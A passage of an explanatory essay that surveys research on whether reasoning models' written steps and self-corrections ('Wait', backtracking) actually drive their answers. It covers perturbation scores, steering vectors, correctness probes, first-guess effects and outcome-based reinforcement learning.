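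The size of the alteration hardly mattered. On each task, adding 1 to a number and more than doubling it produced wrong-answer rates within 4 percentage points of each other. The sixteenfold increase on the harder task suggests that Gemma was mostly relying on an answer it could reach without the trace, although a model that checked each written sum might well have missed more errors on that task too. Other differences between the tasks may have contributed. A word problem often states the original number, so the model can recover it by rereading the question, and the individual sums in the arithmetic set may be harder.

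Few of Gemma's recoveries on word problems looked like self-corrections. A language-model judge classified 94.5% of all its continuations on these problems as silent and 1.6% as explicit. Jia and Mu found that this division depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Across their full set of recoveries, which also covers harder tasks, the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% under four versions of the prompt. Human annotators thought the standard version counted too many continuations as self-corrections. The rate of wrong answers doesn't depend on how the judge is instructed.

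The same study includes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which ended with a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases on a broad set of hard puzzles, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute the lower rate to a habit of checking that the model acquired in training. But they altered steps in the solution that the model writes after its trace, when it has already worked out an answer. The model could easily have returned to that answer, which would be answer-driven revision.

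Silent recovery seems to be rare when nobody has planted an error. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched unedited solutions from five leading models that had no reasoning training for mistakes that a later step fixed without comment. In one, GPT-4o sets y equal to 2 × y in a problem about bananas, then uses the correct value of 140 two steps later. Such repairs appeared in 0% to 2.14% of correct solutions, depending on the model and the set of problems. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the answers, which would make these repairs clearly answer-driven. The percentages can't be compared with the 13.3% of overrides in the addition study, because most correct solutions contain no mistake to repair.

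The most direct way to separate the two kinds of revision would be to control the answer that the model expects, but none of these experiments does this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is about decoding answers that a model has committed to before its trace and steering the model towards different ones. Such steering might give the model the false expectation of 254 that the pencil-trace test requires.

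### The True-Thinking Score

The addition study tracks an alteration's effect as far as the next number or the end of the trace. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much each step affects the model's confidence in its answer. It tests every step twice, once for whether the step is necessary (altering it lowers confidence even though the earlier steps are intact) and once for whether it is sufficient (it supports the answer even when the earlier steps are wrong).

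To measure confidence, they cut the trace off directly after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. To alter a step, they add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in it. If it has no numbers, they delete it. The score combines two differences:

> necessity = confidence with the step intact − confidence with the step altered, when the earlier steps are intact
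>
> sufficiency = confidence with the step intact − confidence with the step altered, when the earlier steps are altered too
>
> True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a wrong step that moves the model away from its answer scores as highly as a right step that moves it just as strongly towards that answer.

Here are some invented figures for two steps in the pencil trace, where the answer is 264.

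| Step | Earlier steps intact: step intact, altered | Earlier steps altered: step intact, altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 18 = 54" | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.15 | ½ × (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20 |
| "Let me check. 264 + 150 = 414." | 0.990, 0.988 | 0.034, 0.030 | ½ × (0.002 + 0.004) = 0.003 |

Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by an average of at most half a percentage point. By this threshold, the multiplication is operative and the check is decorative.

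By this standard, a large share of steps in recent open models are decorative. On MATH problems, the share was nearly 60% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super. Larger models generally had a smaller share, but Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had a larger one than Nemotron3-Super, with 120 billion.

A few steps account for most of the effect. In traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average step scored about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within a trace, though later steps tended to score higher. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, the steps a reader would be least likely to suspect of having little effect.

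### Checks that the model doesn't use

Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one trace, the model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute", repeats the calculation with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step in this passage scored below 0.005. In another trace, Nemotron3-Nano checks a trigonometric identity, and altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

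Neither example is a failure in itself, because both are confirmatory checks and a model that is already nearly certain can't become much more certain. It's more worrying that altering the second check didn't lower confidence. The altered version contained false equations. A model that was really checking its answer might have noticed them and become less confident, but it might equally have recognized them as false and dismissed them.

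Zhao and colleagues also describe a clearer failure. They altered the numbers in the steps before a check but left the check correct, so the trace contained both an error and the means of correcting it. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but at other times it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer, even though its own words gave it a reason to revise.

The researchers tried to make the model use such checks. They took the average internal state of steps with very high scores, subtracted the average state of steps that scored 0, and added the resulting direction to the tokens of the ignored check at a single layer. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases, so the model could often use the check, although it hadn't done so unaided. Similarly, Tsui's ordinary models could correct their errors once someone added "Wait".

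The 51% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the researchers selected cases that the model had got wrong, so any disturbance could only improve the result. In a related test, they subtracted the direction from altered steps that had misled a model. This corrected 35% to 91% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems, while random changes of the same size corrected 21% to 77%. The chosen direction did better in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 39 percentage points, so it has some specific effect, but a good part of the recovery comes from disturbing the step at all.

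The opposite test gave stronger evidence. The researchers added the direction to altered steps that a model had been ignoring, and the model began to follow the errors. As a result, 14% to 60% of its right answers became wrong, compared with usually fewer than 7% after random changes. Adding the direction also nearly tripled the model's attention to the step.

### From a low score to an idle step

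A low score means that altering a step made little difference to the answer. The model may still have used the step if something else in the trace could have led it to the same answer. Similarly, if two marksmen each fire a fatal shot, the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired.

The addition study contains an example of such redundancy. The last two steps of each trace both contain the total. When the researchers altered only the final mention, the model always gave the user the original answer, but when they altered both, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time. If they had tested only the final mention, they would have classified it as decorative.

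The sufficiency term is partly a remedy for this. In a post about the score, Zhao and colleagues argue that a step's faithfulness depends on more than what happens when someone perturbs it. Applying the same reasoning to the two copies of 511 shows how the term helps. With the first copy intact, altering the second raises the share of 641s from presumably zero to 21.1%, which gives a necessity of about 0.21. With the first copy altered, altering the second raises the share from 9.4% to 100%, which gives a sufficiency of about 0.91. The average is 0.56, which is too high to call the second copy decorative.

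The remedy can fail when there are more than two sources. Suppose a trace gives the total three times, and the model outputs whichever total appears at least twice. Altering the third mention changes nothing while the first two are intact. Once the first two are altered, keeping the third intact doesn't preserve the answer, because the right total appears only once. The third mention therefore scores 0, although the model gives it the same weight as the others. *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (Gao, 2023) uses a measure from game theory that handles such cases better. The Shapley value averages a part's effect over every possible order of adding the parts, and it would give each of the three mentions a third of the credit. The exact calculation is impractical for long traces because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of steps.

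The question also stays unchanged when the score is measured, so a model that can work out 3 × 18 from it will hardly be affected when someone changes the 54 in its trace. The model might still read the 54 from the trace when nobody has changed it.

Another problem is that forcing an early answer can understate the importance of early steps. After the first line of a hard solution, the model's confidence in the answer might be 1% whether the line is intact or altered, so the line scores close to 0 even if the whole solution depends on it. This could partly explain why later steps tend to score higher.

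This is a serious limitation for studying self-correction. When a model writes "this split has gone wrong, start again", the sentence has its effect through the new attempt that follows. To compute the score, researchers cut the trace off before that attempt begins and ask the model for an answer immediately. A sentence that saved the solution could therefore get the same score as a "Wait" that did nothing.

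The caution from the addition study also applies here. Changing a number by 1, 2 or 3 usually makes it disagree with the surrounding text, and such disagreement led GPT-OSS-20B to stop relying on the altered number. A step could therefore seem unnecessary because the model disregarded the altered number, even if it used the step in the original trace. In the sufficiency test, the numbers in every earlier step are wrong, so the conditions are even less like the model's ordinary reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and say that it may not capture every causal route, but they don't discuss this possibility.

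Their best evidence that many low-scoring steps are dispensable comes from deleting many at once. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in each trace and asked for an answer again, Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been backups for one another, deleting them together should have lowered accuracy more.

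They also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano on 300 traces shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a reduction of 66%, but it's a third.) So the model could learn to solve these problems in fewer steps. The deletion test can't show that the deleted steps had no effect when the model first wrote them, because the model may have written the remaining steps only because of them. For example, a calculation can lead the model to write a line that contains the answer, and the model can then give that answer even if the calculation is deleted.

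To find out what a step contributes to the text after it, researchers have to remove it and let the model write the rest again. The model may write the missing step again a few lines later, so *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly until similar content no longer comes back. Critical planning statements tended to return after a single removal, so a test that removed them only once would make them look unimportant, but keeping them out altogether had large effects.

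## What happens inside the network before a model backtracks

Several research groups have looked inside the network just before a revision begins to find what triggers it, since altering or removing reasoning steps doesn't show this.

The internal state that each layer updates for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, known as activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model is writing, to see how the text changes. They usually compute it as a difference between averages:

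> steering vector = average activation where the behaviour occurs − average activation overall

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) just before backtracking and (1, 2) overall, the vector would be the difference, (2, −1). When adding a vector makes a model backtrack, we know that this change in the activations can cause backtracking. Backtracking may have a different cause when no vector is added.

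### A direction already present in the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on R1's traces. They collected the distilled model's responses to 300 prompts, used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking sentences, and computed steering vectors from activations at various distances before those sentences.

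The best vectors came from around layer 10 of 32, and from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking. At that point the model has usually just begun the last sentence before it backtracks. The vector could therefore capture an error the model has already made or a sign that the attempt is going badly, but not an error at the end of that sentence.

The researchers also ran the base model over the same traces and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Both were about equally effective at making the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither made the base model backtrack.

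Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed a representation the base model already had. Signs that a writer is about to change course help predict text, so the base model may well represent them. On this interpretation, fine-tuning taught the model to change course itself when those signs appeared.

Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector simply raised the probability of the word "Wait". They used the logit lens, which shows which tokens a direction would make more likely if it went straight to the model's output. By this measure, the layer-10 vector from the base model did not make "wait" or "but" more likely. Some vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through further processing in the later layers.

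The steering vector's effect on actual backtracking is harder to measure, because the researchers counted "wait" and "hmm" as a share of all words. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. At the two highest steering strengths in that comparison, the figure was 48%, so many of the extra uses may not have involved backtracking. GPT-4o may have been too strict, since the researchers' own reading put the share of true cases at about 83%. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" more common, though much less than the vector did.

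Without steering, the direction predicted backtracking poorly. It was present to some degree almost everywhere in the traces, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. They did not test whether it becomes stronger after an error, which we would need to know before calling it an error signal.

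Some triggers for backtracking may have nothing to do with errors. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that distilled models' choice between straightforward and backtracking reasoning correlates with irrelevant wording rather than the problem's structure. Starting the response with "Okay," instead of "Let" could change its length, structure and accuracy. The models also tended to backtrack on factual questions, where it did harm, and to backtrack too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it helped.

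Inside the network, too, producing the word "wait" can be separate from revising. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke down the activations of the same distilled model into 32,768 features and estimated how much each one affected the probability of "wait" as the next token. Turning up the features that promoted the word often just produced "WaitWait...". Several features that suppressed it had other effects, such as making the model restart from an earlier approach, express uncertainty or finish its answer.

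### Confidence and uncertainty

Uncertainty is an obvious candidate for what triggers a revision. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed separate vectors for backtracking and for sentences in which a model says how sure it is. The most effective layers for the two behaviours were the same or adjacent (layer 12 for both in the Llama model, for example). On 50 new tasks, adding either vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

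These vectors came partly from activations within the labelled sentences, so they may capture the wording of backtracking and uncertainty as well as what leads to them. The experiment also doesn't show whether uncertainty causes backtracking.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested that connection in three models with 32 billion parameters. They identified each sentence in which a model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. After each one, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the rating the model predicted. They computed a confidence direction from the difference between average activations at high and low ratings. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between activations at final proposals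 and at earlier ones.

They then added or subtracted each direction and measured the model's confidence rating and the probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But". The table gives the range across the three models.

| Change to the activations | Probability of a backtracking word | Confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Add the confidence direction | −22 to −34 points | +0.9 to +1.2 |
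| Subtract the confidence direction | +36 to +42 points | −3.3 to −5.2 |
| Add the commitment direction | −24 to −38 points | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Subtract the commitment direction | +26 to +43 points | −0.3 to −0.6 |

Lowering a model's confidence made it much more likely to backtrack, but making it more likely to backtrack hardly lowered its confidence. We would expect this asymmetry if doubt leads to revision, and it would be harder to explain if the confidence rating were just a by-product of being about to write "Wait".

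The evidence from unsteered traces is weaker. A stronger confidence signal correlated with stopping at the proposed answer in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in the distilled model, where the correlation was zero. In all three models, a weaker signal was associated with a higher probability of a backtracking word. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning, while the distilled model learned from R1's traces. This difference might explain the result, but three models are too few to tell, and Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping.

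Even if low confidence triggers revision, the revision responds to a reason only if that confidence tracks something relevant. In about 87% of traces the models proposed only one distinct answer, yet they proposed an answer about eight times on average. They may have continued until their confidence rose, but repeating a conclusion justifies more confidence only if each repetition involves a fairly independent check. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had spent a lot of time and would go with its answer, but time spent is a reason to stop, not a reason to believe the answer.

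*Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a related distinction between uses of "wait" before and after the answer's probability jumps. Those before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while those after it tend to introduce a check or a restatement. Low confidence explains the first group more naturally than the second.

### Probes for right and wrong answers

Confidence can be misplaced, so researchers have also looked for signs of whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the traces of six reasoning models into passages that each ended in an intermediate answer. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each passage to predict whether its answer was correct.

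For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems, the best probe accuracy was 79%. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have done nearly as well. A better measure is the chance that the probe scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. This was 84% for the same model on MATH and over 90% for the largest distilled Qwen model on AIME problems. The paper reports values above 70% throughout, but one of its tables gives 67% for the Llama model on logic puzzles.

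The probes may have partly detected how hard a problem was. Before the model had written an answer, they could already predict, though less accurately, whether it would be right, and at that point there was no wrong answer to detect. Their predictions improved again just before the answer appeared, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

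Training on long traces seems to strengthen the signal, since a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. But the models don't use the signal efficiently. When the researchers stopped the distilled Llama model as soon as the probe's score passed 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%). Without this early stop, the model kept checking answers that were probably right according to the probe's reading of its activations. The researchers didn't intervene on the signal itself, so they didn't test whether it makes the model revise wrong answers.

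### How a Countdown model recognises a solution

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did intervene, though in a much simpler setting, in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero. The model learned to try one combination after another and label each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it rejected four combinations before reaching 40 × 14 ÷ 20.

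Just before the model wrote its verdict, probes at most layers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it had found a solution. The model also used this information, since adding the probe's direction to the activations could make it give the wrong verdict, whether or not it had found a solution.

The researchers traced part of the mechanism to attention heads. When the model reached the right result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. In a test of 300 cases, turning off three heads in layer 17 almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it labelled the solution "not" and kept searching.

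This is unusually direct evidence that a model's verdict depends on the relevant reason. The combination is a solution because it equals the target, and the model can't accept it without the heads that draw on the target. However, the heads seem to signal success, with rejection as the default. A model that compares the written result with the target would presumably also accept a false sum whose result was written as 28. Most reasoning problems don't include the answer in the question, so the model has nothing comparable to check against.

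The researchers tried similar interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. They had to turn off hundreds of heads, and the model usually recovered. It first rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The intervention had caused a false verdict, and the model withdrew it for a correct and specific reason. The researchers turned the heads off only when a verdict was due, so the model could probably use them again for the correction.

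### A clash with the first guess

Testing for answer-driven revision requires controlling the answer the model expects. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) comes close to doing this.

Researchers measured a model's expectation by making it answer each question 64 times without a reasoning trace. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess for the number of r's in "strawberry" was 2. Its trace correctly reached 3, then kept returning to the question.

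The researchers split each set of questions in half according to how far the guesses were from the model's final answer. Across three reasoning models and tasks that included letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further off. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves, so most of the extra text came afterwards. This is some evidence against the explanation that harder questions produce both worse guesses and longer traces.

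Dang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on short statements about particular letter-counting questions. Some statements gave the model a false expectation on questions where its guess had been close, and others gave it a true expectation on questions where its guess had been far off. The controls were models fine-tuned on statements about other questions.

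| Expectation given to the model | Trace length, control | Trace length, after the change | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, where the guess had been close | 355.5 tokens | 454.9 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| True, where the guess had been far off | 600.8 tokens | 412.1 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |

This resembles the test in which someone leads the model to expect 254 pencils. A false expectation lengthened the traces by 28%, and a true one shortened them by 31%. The expected answer therefore influences how much the model reconsiders, as answer-driven revision predicts.

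The expectation had less influence on the model's conclusion. A false expectation lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, so in most cases the model seems to have rechecked its count and kept it. The researchers did not record whether the model changed any sound steps. An expectation could start a check whose outcome still depends on the letters in the word.

Whether the clash is a good reason to check depends on how reliable the guess is. In the main letter-counting test, this model's immediate answers were right 17% of the time, compared with 73% after reasoning, so when the two conflict, the guess is usually the one to distrust. On the 2024 AIME, none of the three models guessed more than 3.3% of the answers correctly. Checking once because of such a guess might still be sensible, but doubting the reasoned answer repeatedly would be a poor response to the evidence.

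In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the input as soon as the model reached its first answer. This shortened the text after that answer by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. They think the question reactivates the guess, partly because the model's attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level just before the model reflected. But a model also needs the question to check whether it has solved the right problem. Deleting the question may have prevented useful checks as well as pointless ones, so the fine-tuning experiment is better evidence for the role of the guess.

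### Revision without written steps

Some models do their intermediate work without writing it out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies one of them, HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Cui and Ye could read off the answer the model would have given after each pass. They used 260 four-option questions, with 30 passes per question and 25 orderings of the options.

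In one example, the model was told that starfish aren't fish and asked how they are classified. Its leading answer was first "fish", then "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a backtrack if one option leads for at least three consecutive passes and a different one later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases with plausible wrong options. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question's wording, and in 52% the new option was correct.

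Cases with a backtrack were 34% more accurate than cases without one. This is probably a relative difference, which would mean about 52% accuracy compared with 39%. If it were 34 percentage points, the cases without a backtrack would be right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The comparison doesn't prove that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, since the two groups contain different questions.

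The breakdown of abandoned options is also odd because it includes only the three wrong options. Either the model never abandoned a right answer or the count leaves out cases where it did. Chance would then be about 33%, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use, but 72% is still far higher.

Imitating phrases such as "Wait" can't explain these revisions, because the model writes nothing between its first preference and its last. The revisions also follow a sensible pattern, moving from an option that resembles the question towards one that more often answers it.

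Yet the experiment doesn't show that the model registers its first preference as wrong. The switch might come from a quick association that favors "fish" and a slower one that favors "echinoderm" and eventually overtakes it.

The finding also may not apply to models that write out their steps. HUGINN repeatedly updates one set of activations and chooses among four given options. A reasoning model has to write tokens that stay in its input, generate its own candidate answers, and find errors that may be thousands of tokens back. It may go through similar shifts before it writes a token, but that wouldn't explain why it returns to a step it has already written.

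### Error signals and false alarms

None of these studies has identified a signal in an ordinary trace that rises after errors, stays low after matched correct steps, and is necessary for the correction that follows. Finding one would show that errors cause revisions through an internal state, but the causal chain could still be deviant, like the one in Davidson's example of the climber.

For Fischer and Ravizza, the signal's existence would matter less than which errors it responded to, since it could have gaps like Tony's.

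The signal would be most useful for Wedgwood and Lord's standard, which requires a competence to produce the particular revision. Researchers could check whether the signal was present before a given "Wait", then block it and see whether the correction disappeared. They would also need to know that the signal responded to the error and not to a familiar string, so it should stay low when "3 × 18 = 44" appears in base 20, where the equation is correct.

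Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account requires a rule built into the system, so finding the signal wouldn't be enough. Researchers would also have to show how the network computes it, as Lee and colleagues began to do for Countdown. Boghossian would still ask whether the model takes anything to support its new conclusion, and Burge whether it recognises a reason as a reason. Showing that the signal rises after errors wouldn't settle either question. Kornblith would care mainly about how reliable the signal is, which probes can measure.

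Researchers can steer a model into writing a convincing "Wait" when it has made no error, so the wording can't establish that an error caused the revision. But this doesn't show that the model can't detect errors, just as a smoke alarm that sounds when someone presses the test button can still detect smoke. To tell whether errors cause backtracking, we would have to know what triggers it without steering.

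A model's response to a false alarm is more informative. A model that responds to reasons should check, find nothing wrong and keep the sound step. Consistent with this prediction, when Cheng and colleagues lowered their models' confidence partway through a trace, the models wrote about 2,500 more tokens on average with little change in accuracy. However, the researchers chose steering strengths partly to keep accuracy stable. When Troitskii and colleagues turned up one feature that promotes "wait", accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from 81% to 61%. The false alarm seems to have made the model fail problems it would otherwise have solved.

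## Whether rewarding only the final answer makes the written steps operative

An attempt that fails because of a needless "Wait" earns no reward, so outcome-based training should discourage false alarms that lead to wrong answers. It's less obvious that this training would remove harmless ones or make the answer depend on the rest of the trace, because the training algorithm uses the reward for one answer to adjust the probability of every token before it.

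### One reward for every token

GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, stands for group-relative policy optimisation. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the group:

> advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pencil problem and gets three right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong attempt has one of (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about −0.77. Leaving aside adjustments for length and limits on the size of each update, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage as its credit. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely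 and tokens with negative credit less likely.

One of the right attempts might contain "Wait, 3 × 18 is 54, not 44", which fixed the answer, and later a "Wait." that did nothing. Both get +1.29 per token. A wrong attempt might contain the same good correction followed by a subtraction error, and then the correction gets −0.77. A single group of attempts therefore can't distinguish useful text from useless text.

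The differences start to become visible over many groups. In this invented example, 37.5% of all attempts are correct, and a quarter of them include a useful check.

| Attempts | Share that are right | Average credit per token |
|---|---|---|
| With the useful check | 75% | +0.77 |
| Without the useful check | 25% | −0.26 |
| With a bare "Wait." that has no effect | 37.5% | 0 |

This averaging has an advantage over comparing finished traces with and without a change of course, because attempts in which the model changes course may already have been going badly. The model picks each token partly at random, so if many attempts are identical up to some point, chance decides which of them continue with "Wait". Any lasting difference in their success is an effect of the "Wait" and the text it leads to, much as in a randomised trial.

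In practice, long traces rarely share more than their opening words, so the algorithm relies on the model's parameters to generalize from one context to others like it. If the model's internal states are similar after an error and after an odd-looking but sound step, credit for rechecking the error will also encourage rechecking the sound step.

Averaging also doesn't remove the bare "Wait." Its average credit is 0, so training neither favours nor discourages it, apart from chance. If the model always writes "Wait" before the useful check, the word also receives the check's credit of +0.77, even if the model could have learned to check without it.

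If a model can already get the answer from the question alone, no step it writes in the trace affects the reward, just as the bare "Wait" doesn't.

### Measuring how much the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether outcome-based training makes answers depend more on the trace. Their main measure is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut off a trace of T tokens after its first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it gave after the full trace. If this probability is p_k after k tokens and p_T after the full trace, then

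> CIR = (1 ÷ T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for every k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

The next table gives invented probabilities for two models working on the pencil problem. It uses four evenly spaced cuts, instead of one after every token, to keep the sum short.

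| Model | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters | After the full trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer in the trace | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Has the answer from the start | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | under 0.001 |

For the first model, the four divergences are about 0.71, 0.62, 0.21 and 0, which average 0.38.

A CIR close to 0 is good evidence that the trace hardly affected the answer. A high CIR shows that the model needed the text, but not that it used its meaning. A string of dots would also have a high CIR if the model needed the extra computation. CIR is also an average over the whole trace, so it can't show whether a particular self-correction affected the answer.

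A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough for someone else to follow. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two responses agree and 0 if they don't.

### Tasks that the model learned without its trace

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

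CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all the tasks, improvements in SR had a correlation of 0.57 with improvements in accuracy. For CIR, the correlation was only 0.17, which is not statistically significant.

The researchers suspected that the model was learning many of these tasks without using its trace. To test this, they trained it again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained with traces was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained without them. On the other tasks, it was about 18 points more accurate.

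The traces differed in a similar way. In geometry problems, the model came to write out slopes, line equations and intersection points. When it had to rotate and crop a grid of numbers, its traces shrank to general plans that never showed the grid after each operation, although its accuracy could still improve.

Another experiment suggests that written steps can be useful on the low-scoring tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the model for eight tasks with CIR and SR close to 0, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They left the final answers out of this fine-tuning so that the model would learn how to approach the task and not what to answer.

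| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without fine-tuning, but reached roughly 50% to 63% after fine-tuning on the larger sets of traces. Useful written steps therefore existed for these tasks, and the model did better once it had learned to write them. Outcome rewards alone seem to have improved whatever the model could do without such steps, because it seldom wrote any that training could reinforce. Consistent with this, tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards (correlation of 0.40).

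### A task that requires written steps

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that a model can't learn to solve reliably without a reasoning trace. The input lists arrows between numbered points in no particular order. The arrows form two separate chains of equal length, and the model has to name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point.

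For example, the chains might be 4 → 1 → 6 → 3 and 2 → 8 → 5 → 7, with 4 as the starting point. The model writes one point at a time, and the attempt ends when it writes 3 or 7. The reward is 1 if it ends at 3 and 0 if it ends at 7, whatever it wrote on the way.

The researchers first prove that a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, can't solve this task for chains of every length if it has a fixed number of layers and must answer immediately or after a fixed number of written steps. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, and it relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about which problems a fixed number of parallel stages can solve. If the number of written steps can grow with the chain's length, one layer is enough.

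The reward still doesn't determine how the model uses its steps. The model can follow the arrows directly, writing 1, 6 and 3, or it can wander, usually stepping backwards along the chain and occasionally forwards, until it happens to reach the right end. Both methods earn nearly the full reward if the model almost never crosses to the other chain.

Their main theorem states that training leads a simple one-layer model to the direct method if enough of the examples are easy, meaning that the starting point is within a fixed distance of the end. If a share c of the examples are easy and each chain has n points, each step will follow an arrow forwards with a probability of at least 1 − ε after a training time of

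> at most a constant × n² ÷ (c × ε²)

Halving the permitted error rate ε therefore quadruples this limit. The trained model can also follow chains that start further from the end than any in its training examples.

Without easy examples, when every starting point is at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes unless training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

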